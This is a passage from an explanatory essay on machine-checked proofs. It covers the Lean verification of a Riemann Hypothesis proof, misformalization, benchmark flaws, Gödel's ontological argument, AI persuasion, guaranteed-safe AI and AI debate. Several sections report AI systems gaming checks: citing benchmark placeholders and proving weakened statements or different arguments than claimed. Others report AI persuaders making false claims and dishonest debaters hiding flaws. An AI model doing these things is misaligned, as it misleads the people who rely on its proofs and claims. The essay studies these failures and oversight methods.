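| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
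| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche, comparing the theorems with a separate challenge file | All five matched |
| Lean's own kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |

The exported proof file is nearly 62 gigabytes. The versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean at the time did not process it because it used a kind of definition they did not support, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted it.

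A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they go through Buzzard's four questions and answer yes to the first three:

1. The statement is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had examined before Alpöge's proof existed.
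2. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file.
3. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.

On question 4, they report that Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers had all accepted the exported proof, and they declare "full confidence" in it. No check had rejected the proof, but KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that some of Sutherland's own runs were still unfinished on November 22 because the official kernel can use only one processor core for this file.

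Claude helped Alpöge write the proof and also wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming work. Similar overlap weakened the AI reviews of Enomoto's paper, but it matters less here because Lean's official kernel and nanoda are not Claude's work, the exported file is public, and a checker gives the same result no matter who runs it. Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and reported no errors.

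Sutherland also tested the result in another way. Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias had each shown that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about sums of divisors. Robin's states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

e^γ · n · log log n,

where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,080 the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. For n = 5,040 the inequality fails, since the sum is 19,344 and the limit about 19,237. Sutherland combined Alpöge's theorem with separately formalized proofs of the two equivalences. The resulting theorems passed all the checks, and a reader can understand them without knowing what the zeta function is.

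### Certainty before explanation

By November 21, mathematicians had very strong evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, but nobody had written out a readable proof. They did have an outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide that links each part of the argument to the Lean code, describes three stages:

1. Certain sums over the primes up to x exceed their expected size by at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is as small as one likes. This holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y.
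2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would have an effect on these sums that the bound rules out. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in symmetrical pairs, so a zero with real part 0.3 would require another with real part 0.7. The remaining zeros therefore all have real part exactly 1/2.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses chains of about √x *theta lifts*, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another, along with much of modern number theory. According to Fukui, Alpöge's note credits Claude with choosing the length of these chains. The guide also separates out the later stages, and Lean's kernel confirmed that they work, assuming the bound from the first stage. So people could check how the argument fits together before they understood why its hardest part is true.

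Some mathematicians objected to calling this a proof in the usual sense. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that no human can claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The first objection was fair, and Alpöge had said much the same, but no long proof meets the standard of full certainty. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, but about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the argument.

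A written explanation of a checked theorem can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written proof published with it. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing only code, but anyone who writes up the argument will face it.

On November 25, a rewritten proof of the same five theorems appeared. It included a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than Alpöge's original. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need nearly 48 years to read the original and less than four months to read the compact edition. Independent checks with six kernels finished on November 26.

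Human-readable explanations took longer. Three days after the joint statement, a group of mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a readable proof. Fukui also describes a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them, so its readers still had to rely on Lean for those.

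## Does the checked statement say what the author claims?

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to make sure it is the right statement. A *misformalization* is a formal statement that does not mean what the informal statement means. Buzzard's guide on the Xena blog gives a one-line example, an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

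In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no correct proof exists. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the repaired line had "n = 3" instead of "n ≥ 3". It would cover only cubes, a case mathematicians settled long before Wiles, and Lean would accept a proof of it. So a successful proof is evidence that the formal statement is true, but not that it is as strong as the intended one.

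### Six kinds of misformalization

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, run by Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it, of six kinds:

- *Syntactic* (9 cases). The translator misjudges how Lean reads the notation. One of Paul Erdős's problems asks whether the ratio f(n)/n, for a certain function f, becomes arbitrarily large. A misplaced bracket turned this into the question of whether f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. A ratio of two positive whole numbers is never infinite, so the answer would have been no.
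- *Semantic* (103 cases). The translator overlooks how Lean represents an object. One definition of "all coefficients are odd" covered the coefficient of every power of x. In Lean, x² + x + 1 also has a coefficient of x³, which is 0, and 0 is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition.
- *Misrepresentation* (140 cases). The translator gets the logic wrong or drops a condition that the source states. Another Erdős problem asks whether graphs of a certain kind exist. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices first and asked for a graph on that set, although the solver should have been free to choose the vertices.
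- *Implicit convention* (23 cases). The source relies on something experts take for granted. A problem of Ben Green's concerns two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Must some number from the first set plus some number from the second be composite? Green meant this for large N. The Lean version included N = 1, where both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime.
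- *Reporting* (15 cases). The statement changed as people repeated it. One Erdős problem is about infinite graphs in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size needs *at most* as many colours as there are whole numbers. A later version left out "at most". No graph can satisfy that version, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour.
- *Mathematical* (1 case). The source itself is wrong.

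*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example of a mathematical error from a different collection. The source problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this means x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u swapped. With x = 1 and u = 2, y is 4 and both sides are 16.

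More than four in five of the fixed cases were semantic errors or misrepresentations, so the fault was usually in the translation. Faults in the source were rarer but sometimes more useful to find. Attempts to state one Erdős problem in Lean showed that the original question needed several extra conditions, and the informal version now includes them.

These are only the errors that people noticed. A later audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that did not match their sources, even though a human reviewer has to approve every contribution. Seven of the 14 differed slightly from their sources without being easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

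### Defects in the tests for AI systems

Developers measure AI systems on *benchmarks*, fixed collections of problems, and a misformalized problem distorts the score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for suspicious Lean code and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs reported 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 had a fault that could be certified mechanically, for example by producing a counterexample or by showing that a problem's hypotheses contradict each other. Half of the 398 come from one benchmark, whose files contained axioms or unproved placeholders that an AI system could cite instead of proving the result.

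Neither number is an error rate, because several of the 13 versions are copies of the same benchmark, one problem can produce several findings, and most findings are only warnings. The largest group, with 1,518 findings, is of divisions where the program could not prove that the divisor was nonzero.

One of the contradictory problems was about a repeating sequence and its shortest period N. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N, including 0, is a period of the sequence. But every sequence has period 0, because shifting it by 0 places changes nothing. The hypotheses could therefore never all be true, so an AI system could prove any conclusion from them.

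Defects in formal statements can make benchmark scores too high or too low. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove. Two AI models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, where many statements had been too weak, the corrections lowered the scores.

Even experts can misjudge whether a formal statement is faithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise that omits the hypothesis that the space V is finite-dimensional. They call this hypothesis essential, but the result holds without it. The exercise takes a linear map T on V and asks for a subspace U that shares only 0 with the null space of T (the vectors T sends to 0) and whose image under T is the whole range of T. One can take a basis of the null space, extend it to a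 basis of V, and let U be the span of the added vectors. In infinite dimensions this uses the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version therefore differs from the exercise by being more general, and it is still true.

### What the definitions assume

A statement can look right but use a definition that differs from the one the reader has in mind. Many of Lean's operations return a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. For example, 2/0 = 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers. Similarly, 1/2 × 2 is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0.

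These conventions are deliberate. They save the writer from proving that a denominator is not 0 every time a fraction appears, and theorems that need a nonzero denominator state that condition. They cause trouble when a reader, or an AI translator, assumes the usual meaning.

For example, the zeta function has no value at s = 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Mathlib's definition assigns it the value (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98. This does not affect the Riemann Hypothesis, because Mathlib's statement explicitly excludes s = 1. If the assigned value had been 0 and the statement had not excluded s = 1, the formal hypothesis would have been false, because 1 would have counted as a zero whose real part is not the required 1/2.

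For some theorems, the definitions are much longer than the statement. Under the classification of finite simple groups, every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

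That evidence covers only one kind of mistake. If a faulty definition left a real sporadic group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem could not be proved. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true but weaker. In the extreme case, a definition that every simple group satisfies would make the theorem trivial. To rule this out, someone who knows the sporadic groups well has to read the definitions, which would take less than a week at 1,000 lines a day.

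When a conjecture is unproved, there isn't even a proof to show that the definitions in its formal statement fit together. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib.

### Code that leaves out the main theorem

A formal statement can also be accurate without being the author's main claim. Buzzard reports that for about 38 (13 per cent) of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove, in full generality, Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but which is not the full conjecture.

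OpenAI never claimed otherwise, describing the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished. But a reader who sees a paper listed with Lean code could easily assume Lean has checked the paper's main result.

### A correct formal proof of an incorrect argument

Even when the formal statement is exactly right, a machine check answers only the question of whether the theorem is true. Whether the *written* proof is right is a separate question, and Bastounis and colleagues show with a small example how easily the answers can differ. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT this "proof":

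1. The polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. Both factors are non-negative when x is at least −1.
3. So the polynomial is non-negative too.

Step 1 is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but the product is −1. Step 2 is wrong because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), from which the theorem follows immediately. When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, the model used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result.

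This helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who takes it as a check of the written proof will believe a false factorization. Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI system in this position revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in the process compares the code with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system has to find a different one to succeed.

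Formalization therefore exposes a gap only if whoever does the work reports it. When Fukui's argument about magic squares needed a claim that was not proved in the manuscript, Fukui stated it as a separate, visible hypothesis. If an AI system had found a proof of that claim and inserted it without comment, the theorem would have been established, but the sixty-page manuscript would still have had a gap.

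### Four derivatives or five

The same thing can happen in research papers. In September, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that a smooth fluid flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or become infinitely fast in finite time, under a suitable external force. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the Lean code proves something different from the text.

One of them is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Such a function is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. The lemma solves a differential equation with F on one side and bounds the first m derivatives of the solution by the derivatives of F. The text uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. In outline, the count in the text goes as follows, where |k| is the distance of k from (0,0):

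1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m. That leaves 1/|k|³.
3. About R of the pairs k lie at a distance near R, so together they contribute about R × 1/R³ = 1/R².
4. The sum of 1/R² over R = 1, 2, 3, … is finite, so the bound holds.

With only m + 3 derivatives, this argument would leave the sum of 1/R, which is infinite. So four extra derivatives are just enough, and the Lean proof uses one more than it needs. The bound in the text appears correct, but Lean has not checked it.

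The second mismatch is larger. The proof must show that the pressure contributes little near the edge of a very large ball. The text bounds this contribution using only the size of a certain velocity. The Lean version also uses how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and neither bound can easily replace the other. The text's argument also cites a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof avoids.

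Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem. The Lean proof uses a weaker bound in Lemma 8.6, so the theorem does not depend on saving one derivative. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. But anyone who wants to use the four-derivative version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can rely only on the written argument. OpenAI described its code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for these two bounds.

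### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation with n as a coefficient has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if n does.

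For the equation x + y − n = 0 there is no such n, since x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. The remark then refers to a number that doesn't exist, but a careless translation of it still passes Lean's check. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean verifies that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

A faithful translator would have to notice that n does not exist. The theorem states that no program can do this for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns. This would remain impossible even for a program given the answers to the *halting problem* (whether a given program ever stops), which no program can solve in general. More elaborate definitions of the same type lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues summarize this informally by calling faithful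 translation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is about a translator that must give a definite answer for every text in an infinite family, so it does not imply that any particular paper is hard to translate. A real translator can decline to answer, or can write "suppose that such an n exists" as an explicit hypothesis, which shows readers exactly what the text leaves unproved. Human translators cannot decide all these cases either, and they still produce faithful translations.

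The simpler explanation for the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof is that the code only had to pass Lean's checks. The theorem doesn't explain these mismatches either, because both versions of Lemma 8.6 are well defined, and anyone who compares them can see that one has a 4 where the other has a 5.

### What can be done about it?

The best protection is a statement that other people wrote and examined before the proof existed, as with the Riemann Hypothesis, because the author of the proof cannot then adjust the statement to fit it. *Formal Conjectures* has supplied such statements for other results, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The formal statement in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code also comes from this collection, with changes only to notation and similar details.

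Setting a statement in advance does not make it correct, as the 14 unfaithful statements in the audit show. It also complicates corrections. *Formal Conjectures* never changes a published release, because results from AI systems tested on different versions would not be comparable. Known errors therefore stay in the old release and are corrected in the next one.

A formal statement may match the official problem without capturing the question people care about. The official 2000 description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an external force, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about a fluid without such a force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is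 settled but the main problem is not. The Lean statement matches the official wording, so this is not a misformalization.

Comparison tools such as comparator catch altered definitions and extra axioms, but they do not check whether the statement means what the author claims. They cannot be used on the 38 OpenAI results until someone writes the missing statements.

Testing a definition can reveal much about its meaning. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are simple facts included only to test or support the definitions. A test that x² + x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Known consequences can also serve as tests. When Sutherland derived Robin's inequality from the formal Riemann Hypothesis, he also showed that Mathlib's zeta function behaves as it should, since a wrong definition would be unlikely to lead to the right inequality.

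Google DeepMind also runs its AlphaProof system on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of what it finds are misformalizations. A suspiciously easy proof of a famous conjecture is a warning sign, although people may disagree about what it means. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved one of the Erdős problems. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof did not use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, say that Aristotle exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended.

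AI reviewers can help people decide where to look, but so far only a little. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the faults, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that such a review flags about 80 per cent of problems for experts, so it saves them little reading. Newer models probably do better.

Relying on AI review alone is riskier. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking that the translations matched the originals. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users, including Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 per cent of the statements and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

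Fukui argues that choosing the formal statement is now the real peer review. This seems right if the goal is to know whether a theorem is true. A few experts can read a short statement with well-tested definitions in an afternoon, however long the proof is. But reviewing the formal statement does not check the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if an AI system translated the Lean code back into English, someone would have to check that translation too. They recommend that written proofs go through ordinary peer review even when a Lean proof accompanies them.

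Authors could make it easier to check that the formal statements match their claims by listing the formal theorem that corresponds to each lemma in the text and noting where the two differ. In Enomoto's project, such a comparison revealed extra hypotheses in a formal theorem that Lean had already accepted.

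## Do these lessons reach arguments outside mathematics?

An argument can fail because its conclusion does not follow from its premises, or because one of the premises is false. "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" has only the second fault. A formal version with "all birds can fly" as a hypothesis would pass in Lean, because Lean's kernel checks only whether the conclusion follows.

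This limit seldom matters in mathematics because mathematicians mostly agree about the axioms, but in other fields people usually disagree about the premises. Fukui points out that in medicine, psychology and the social sciences, the correctness of a claim depends on data and measurement. The closest equivalent to a proof checker in those fields is a program that reruns a published analysis on open data, and it cannot determine whether the data measured the right thing.

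A checker can still reveal that some premises contradict one another, which means at least one is false. This happened with a famous argument for the existence of God.

### Gödel's ontological argument

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed Dana Scott notes for a proof that God exists, and Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) use Isabelle to compare the two versions in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*.

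The argument is about what is true in every possible world. One property *entails* another if, in every possible world, everything with the first property also has the second. The only undefined notion is that of a "positive" property. Scott's version has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. If a positive property entails another property, that one is positive too.
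3. Being Godlike is positive.
4. A positive property is positive in every possible world.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

A being is *Godlike* if it has every positive property. An *essence* of x is a property that x has and that entails all of x's other properties. And x has *necessary existence* if, for each essence of x, every possible world contains something with that essence. The proof runs:

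1. Something could have any given positive property. A property that nothing could have would entail everything, including its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation would then be positive as well, which axiom 1 forbids.
2. So, by axiom 3, there could be a Godlike being.
3. Being Godlike is an essence of any Godlike being x. Every property of x is positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive and x would have that instead. By axiom 4 the property is positive in every world, so every Godlike being in every world has it.
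4. By axiom 5 a Godlike being has necessary existence. If one exists in any possible world, then one exists in all of them, including ours.

Gödel's manuscript defines an essence slightly differently. It leaves out the condition that x must *have* the property, and this makes the axioms inconsistent:

1. Nothing could be different from itself, so "being different from itself" entails every property. By Gödel's definition it is therefore an essence of everything.
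2. If anything had necessary existence, every world would have to contain something different from itself. So nothing could have necessary existence.
3. Necessary existence therefore entails every property too. It is positive by axiom 5, so by axiom 2 every property is positive.
4. This contradicts axiom 1.

Nobody noticed the contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument from the early 1970s until 2013, when a theorem prover called Leo-II found it (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo 2016, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*). The search began because another program, Nitpick, had found a model of Scott's axioms but could not find one without the extra condition (Benzmüller 2022, *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*). Leo-II arrived at the property "being different from itself" by blind guessing, and people then needed a good deal of time to understand its proof (Kirchner,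 Benzmüller and Zalta 2019, *Computer Science and Metaphysics*).

Scott had added the condition because it seemed natural, without knowing that it removed a contradiction. Gödel may have left it out by mistake, since some of his earlier notes include it.

### What the checks leave open

Nitpick's model of Scott's axioms has one possible world with one thing in it. If that thing is a pebble and "positive" means "true of the pebble", all five axioms are true and the pebble is Godlike. So the axioms are consistent, but this is no evidence that they are true of the actual world when "positive" has anything like its usual meaning. Benzmüller and Scott also show that if one states the axioms for negative properties instead, the same proof establishes that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists.

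Formal work can show what else someone who accepts an argument's premises must accept. Scott's axioms imply *modal collapse*, the claim that whatever is true is necessarily true. Suppose it rained yesterday. Then the Godlike being has the property of existing in a world where it rained yesterday. Being Godlike entails all of this being's properties, and every possible world contains a Godlike being, so it rained yesterday in every possible world. Anyone who thinks yesterday could have been dry has to reject a premise. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had worked this out by hand, and theorem provers confirmed it. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed the result, while others have changed the axioms to avoid it.

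Benzmüller (2026) used `#print axioms` in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* to list the premises behind each theorem. Both the existence proof and the collapse need only one assumption about how possible worlds are related: if world A is possible relative to world B, then B is possible relative to A. Weakening the logic to that assumption therefore does not prevent the collapse.

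Computer experiments also led to a much shorter argument, which Benzmüller describes in the 2022 article. It has three axioms: being different from itself is not positive, whatever a positive property entails is positive, and being Godlike is positive. Here "entails" refers only to the things in one world. If nothing had a certain positive property, that property would entail being different from itself, which is not positive. So every positive property belongs to something, which means something is Godlike. The short version makes it easy to see that a skeptic should object to the third axiom, because anyone who accepts it along with the first two has already accepted that a Godlike being exists.

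### AI-written arguments about the world

Philosophers had decades to examine Gödel's few premises, but someone talking to an AI model about politics may hear twenty factual claims in ten minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues in all.

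Of eight persuasion strategies, giving facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers then had an AI model with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

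| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | no clear change | +4.9 points |

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not more persuasive. They found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. A listener who checked three of the 22 at random would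 have about a one in three chance of finding all three accurate.

The study shows that people can find an argument more convincing even as its premises become less reliable. It did not measure how often AI persuades people of false claims, because the opinions it tested were about policy and are not simply true or false. In four later experiments, people chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI was more persuasive than the humans, even the experts.

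A convincing argument is also weak evidence that its author had any reason to believe the conclusion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) instructs an AI model to argue for a given answer whether or not it is correct, to lie if that helps, and never to change sides.

### Proofs that an AI system is safe

If a good argument that an AI system is safe is weak evidence, one could demand a proof instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines what must not happen, and a *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is right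 or that the specification covers everything people care about.

A simple example is a program that gives a patient a dose of a drug every six hours. Suppose that in the world model, half of the drug leaves the body between doses, and the specification requires the level to stay below 100 milligrams. With doses of 50 milligrams, the level after each dose is 50, then 75, then 87.5, and so on. A proof assistant could verify that it never reaches 100. But if a patient with weak kidneys clears only a quarter of the drug in six hours, the level climbs towards 200 and the patient gets an overdose, even though the proof is still correct.

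*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends making the world model cautious where possible, so that it covers more than is likely to happen. The model could allow for patients who keep up to 80 per cent of the drug between doses. The largest provably safe dose would then be 20 milligrams, but that dose never takes an ordinary patient's level above 40 and may be too low to work. The specification could also be wrong, since a level below 100 may be dangerous for someone who takes another medicine. This error resembles misformalization, but reading the definitions more carefully would not reveal it, because it depends on facts about the body, such as how the kidneys clear a drug.

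The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a proof puts this limit at one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1 per cent, and a stronger proof would hardly reduce it.

This objection seems right about the limits of such a proof, but it is not a reason to do without one. The proof rules out one kind of failure, and writing down the world model gives doctors a specific assumption about kidneys to dispute. Frege could likewise identify the faulty axiom because he had written his axioms down. The proposal is most promising where people already have well-tested models, and least promising for an AI system that can affect almost anything.

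### Debate between AI systems

Where no formal check exists, two AI systems could look for faults in each other's arguments while a person judges, as Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One system makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones, the other picks one of these to attack, and they continue until they reach a point the judge can settle directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of software, where the judge may only need to find out which version of a library the software uses, without reading the rest.

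This works if the honest debater can find the false step. But a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can locate the flaw. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave remainder 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work for numbers with hundreds of digits, although nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

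Suppose that x is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor x to find it. If the opponent picks a range at random, the judge will probably see a true claim. Similar arguments arose unplanned in earlier experiments with debate. The reviewer of Fukui's magic-square manuscript likewise expected an error without knowing where it was.

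In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, a *prover* still breaks up the claim, but the opponent, now an *estimator*, only assigns probabilities. In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether 90 per cent is too high or too low. If right, the prover gains the size of the error, and if wrong, loses it. If the prover picks a claim at random and says "too low", a judge who could settle the matter would award 0.1 points nine times out of ten and take away 0.9 points the tenth time. The average gain is zero, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

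They prove that an honest estimator can do this with computing effort comparable to the prover's, provided the prover makes only a few smaller claims at a time. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and two of the eight are overturned at random. Each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion is certain to change because the majority is lost, so ρ is 4.

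A proof in which all ten steps are necessary is less stable. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1/10 chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. For a proof with a thousand necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. The method therefore suits conclusions with overlapping evidence, as in much of science and law, better than it suits mathematical proofs. It rejects some correct arguments because it cannot distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a false one.

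The main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found the mistake and corrected the definition.

Every version of debate also depends on the judge answering the last small question correctly. The evidence on judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped only human judges, a discouraging result for anyone hoping to save human time by using a weaker AI model as the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives a more negative assessment of debate.

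### Which habits carry over?

The most useful habit from formal work may be to look for a counter-model, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Odifreddi and Gomes recently claimed that modal collapse, in which everything true is necessarily true, is unavoidable in any argument like Gödel's where the positive properties form a structure called an ultrafilter and God generates it. Benzmüller's *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) refutes this with a model that has two possible worlds and one individual, who exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly those the individual has there. They form an ultrafilter of the required kind, and the individual is Godlike in both worlds, but a statement can still be true in one world and false in the other. The model also identifies axiom 4 as the premise that causes the collapse. That axiom fails here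 because a property can be positive in one world and not in the other.

The same habit works on everyday arguments. Suppose an AI model recommends a lower speed limit for a town because a neighbouring town introduced one and its accidents fell from 100 a year to 70. The model adds a dozen accurate facts about braking distances and injuries. But the neighbouring town also opened a bypass that year, and traffic through its centre fell from 10,000 cars a day to 7,000. The model's facts are all still true, but accidents per car have not changed, so the fall in accidents is no evidence that the speed limit worked.

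The counter-model exposes the argument's unstated premise that traffic stayed about the same. Once someone writes the premise down, the two sides can identify the step they disagree about and look up the traffic figures. Checking every fact about braking distances would not have settled the disagreement.
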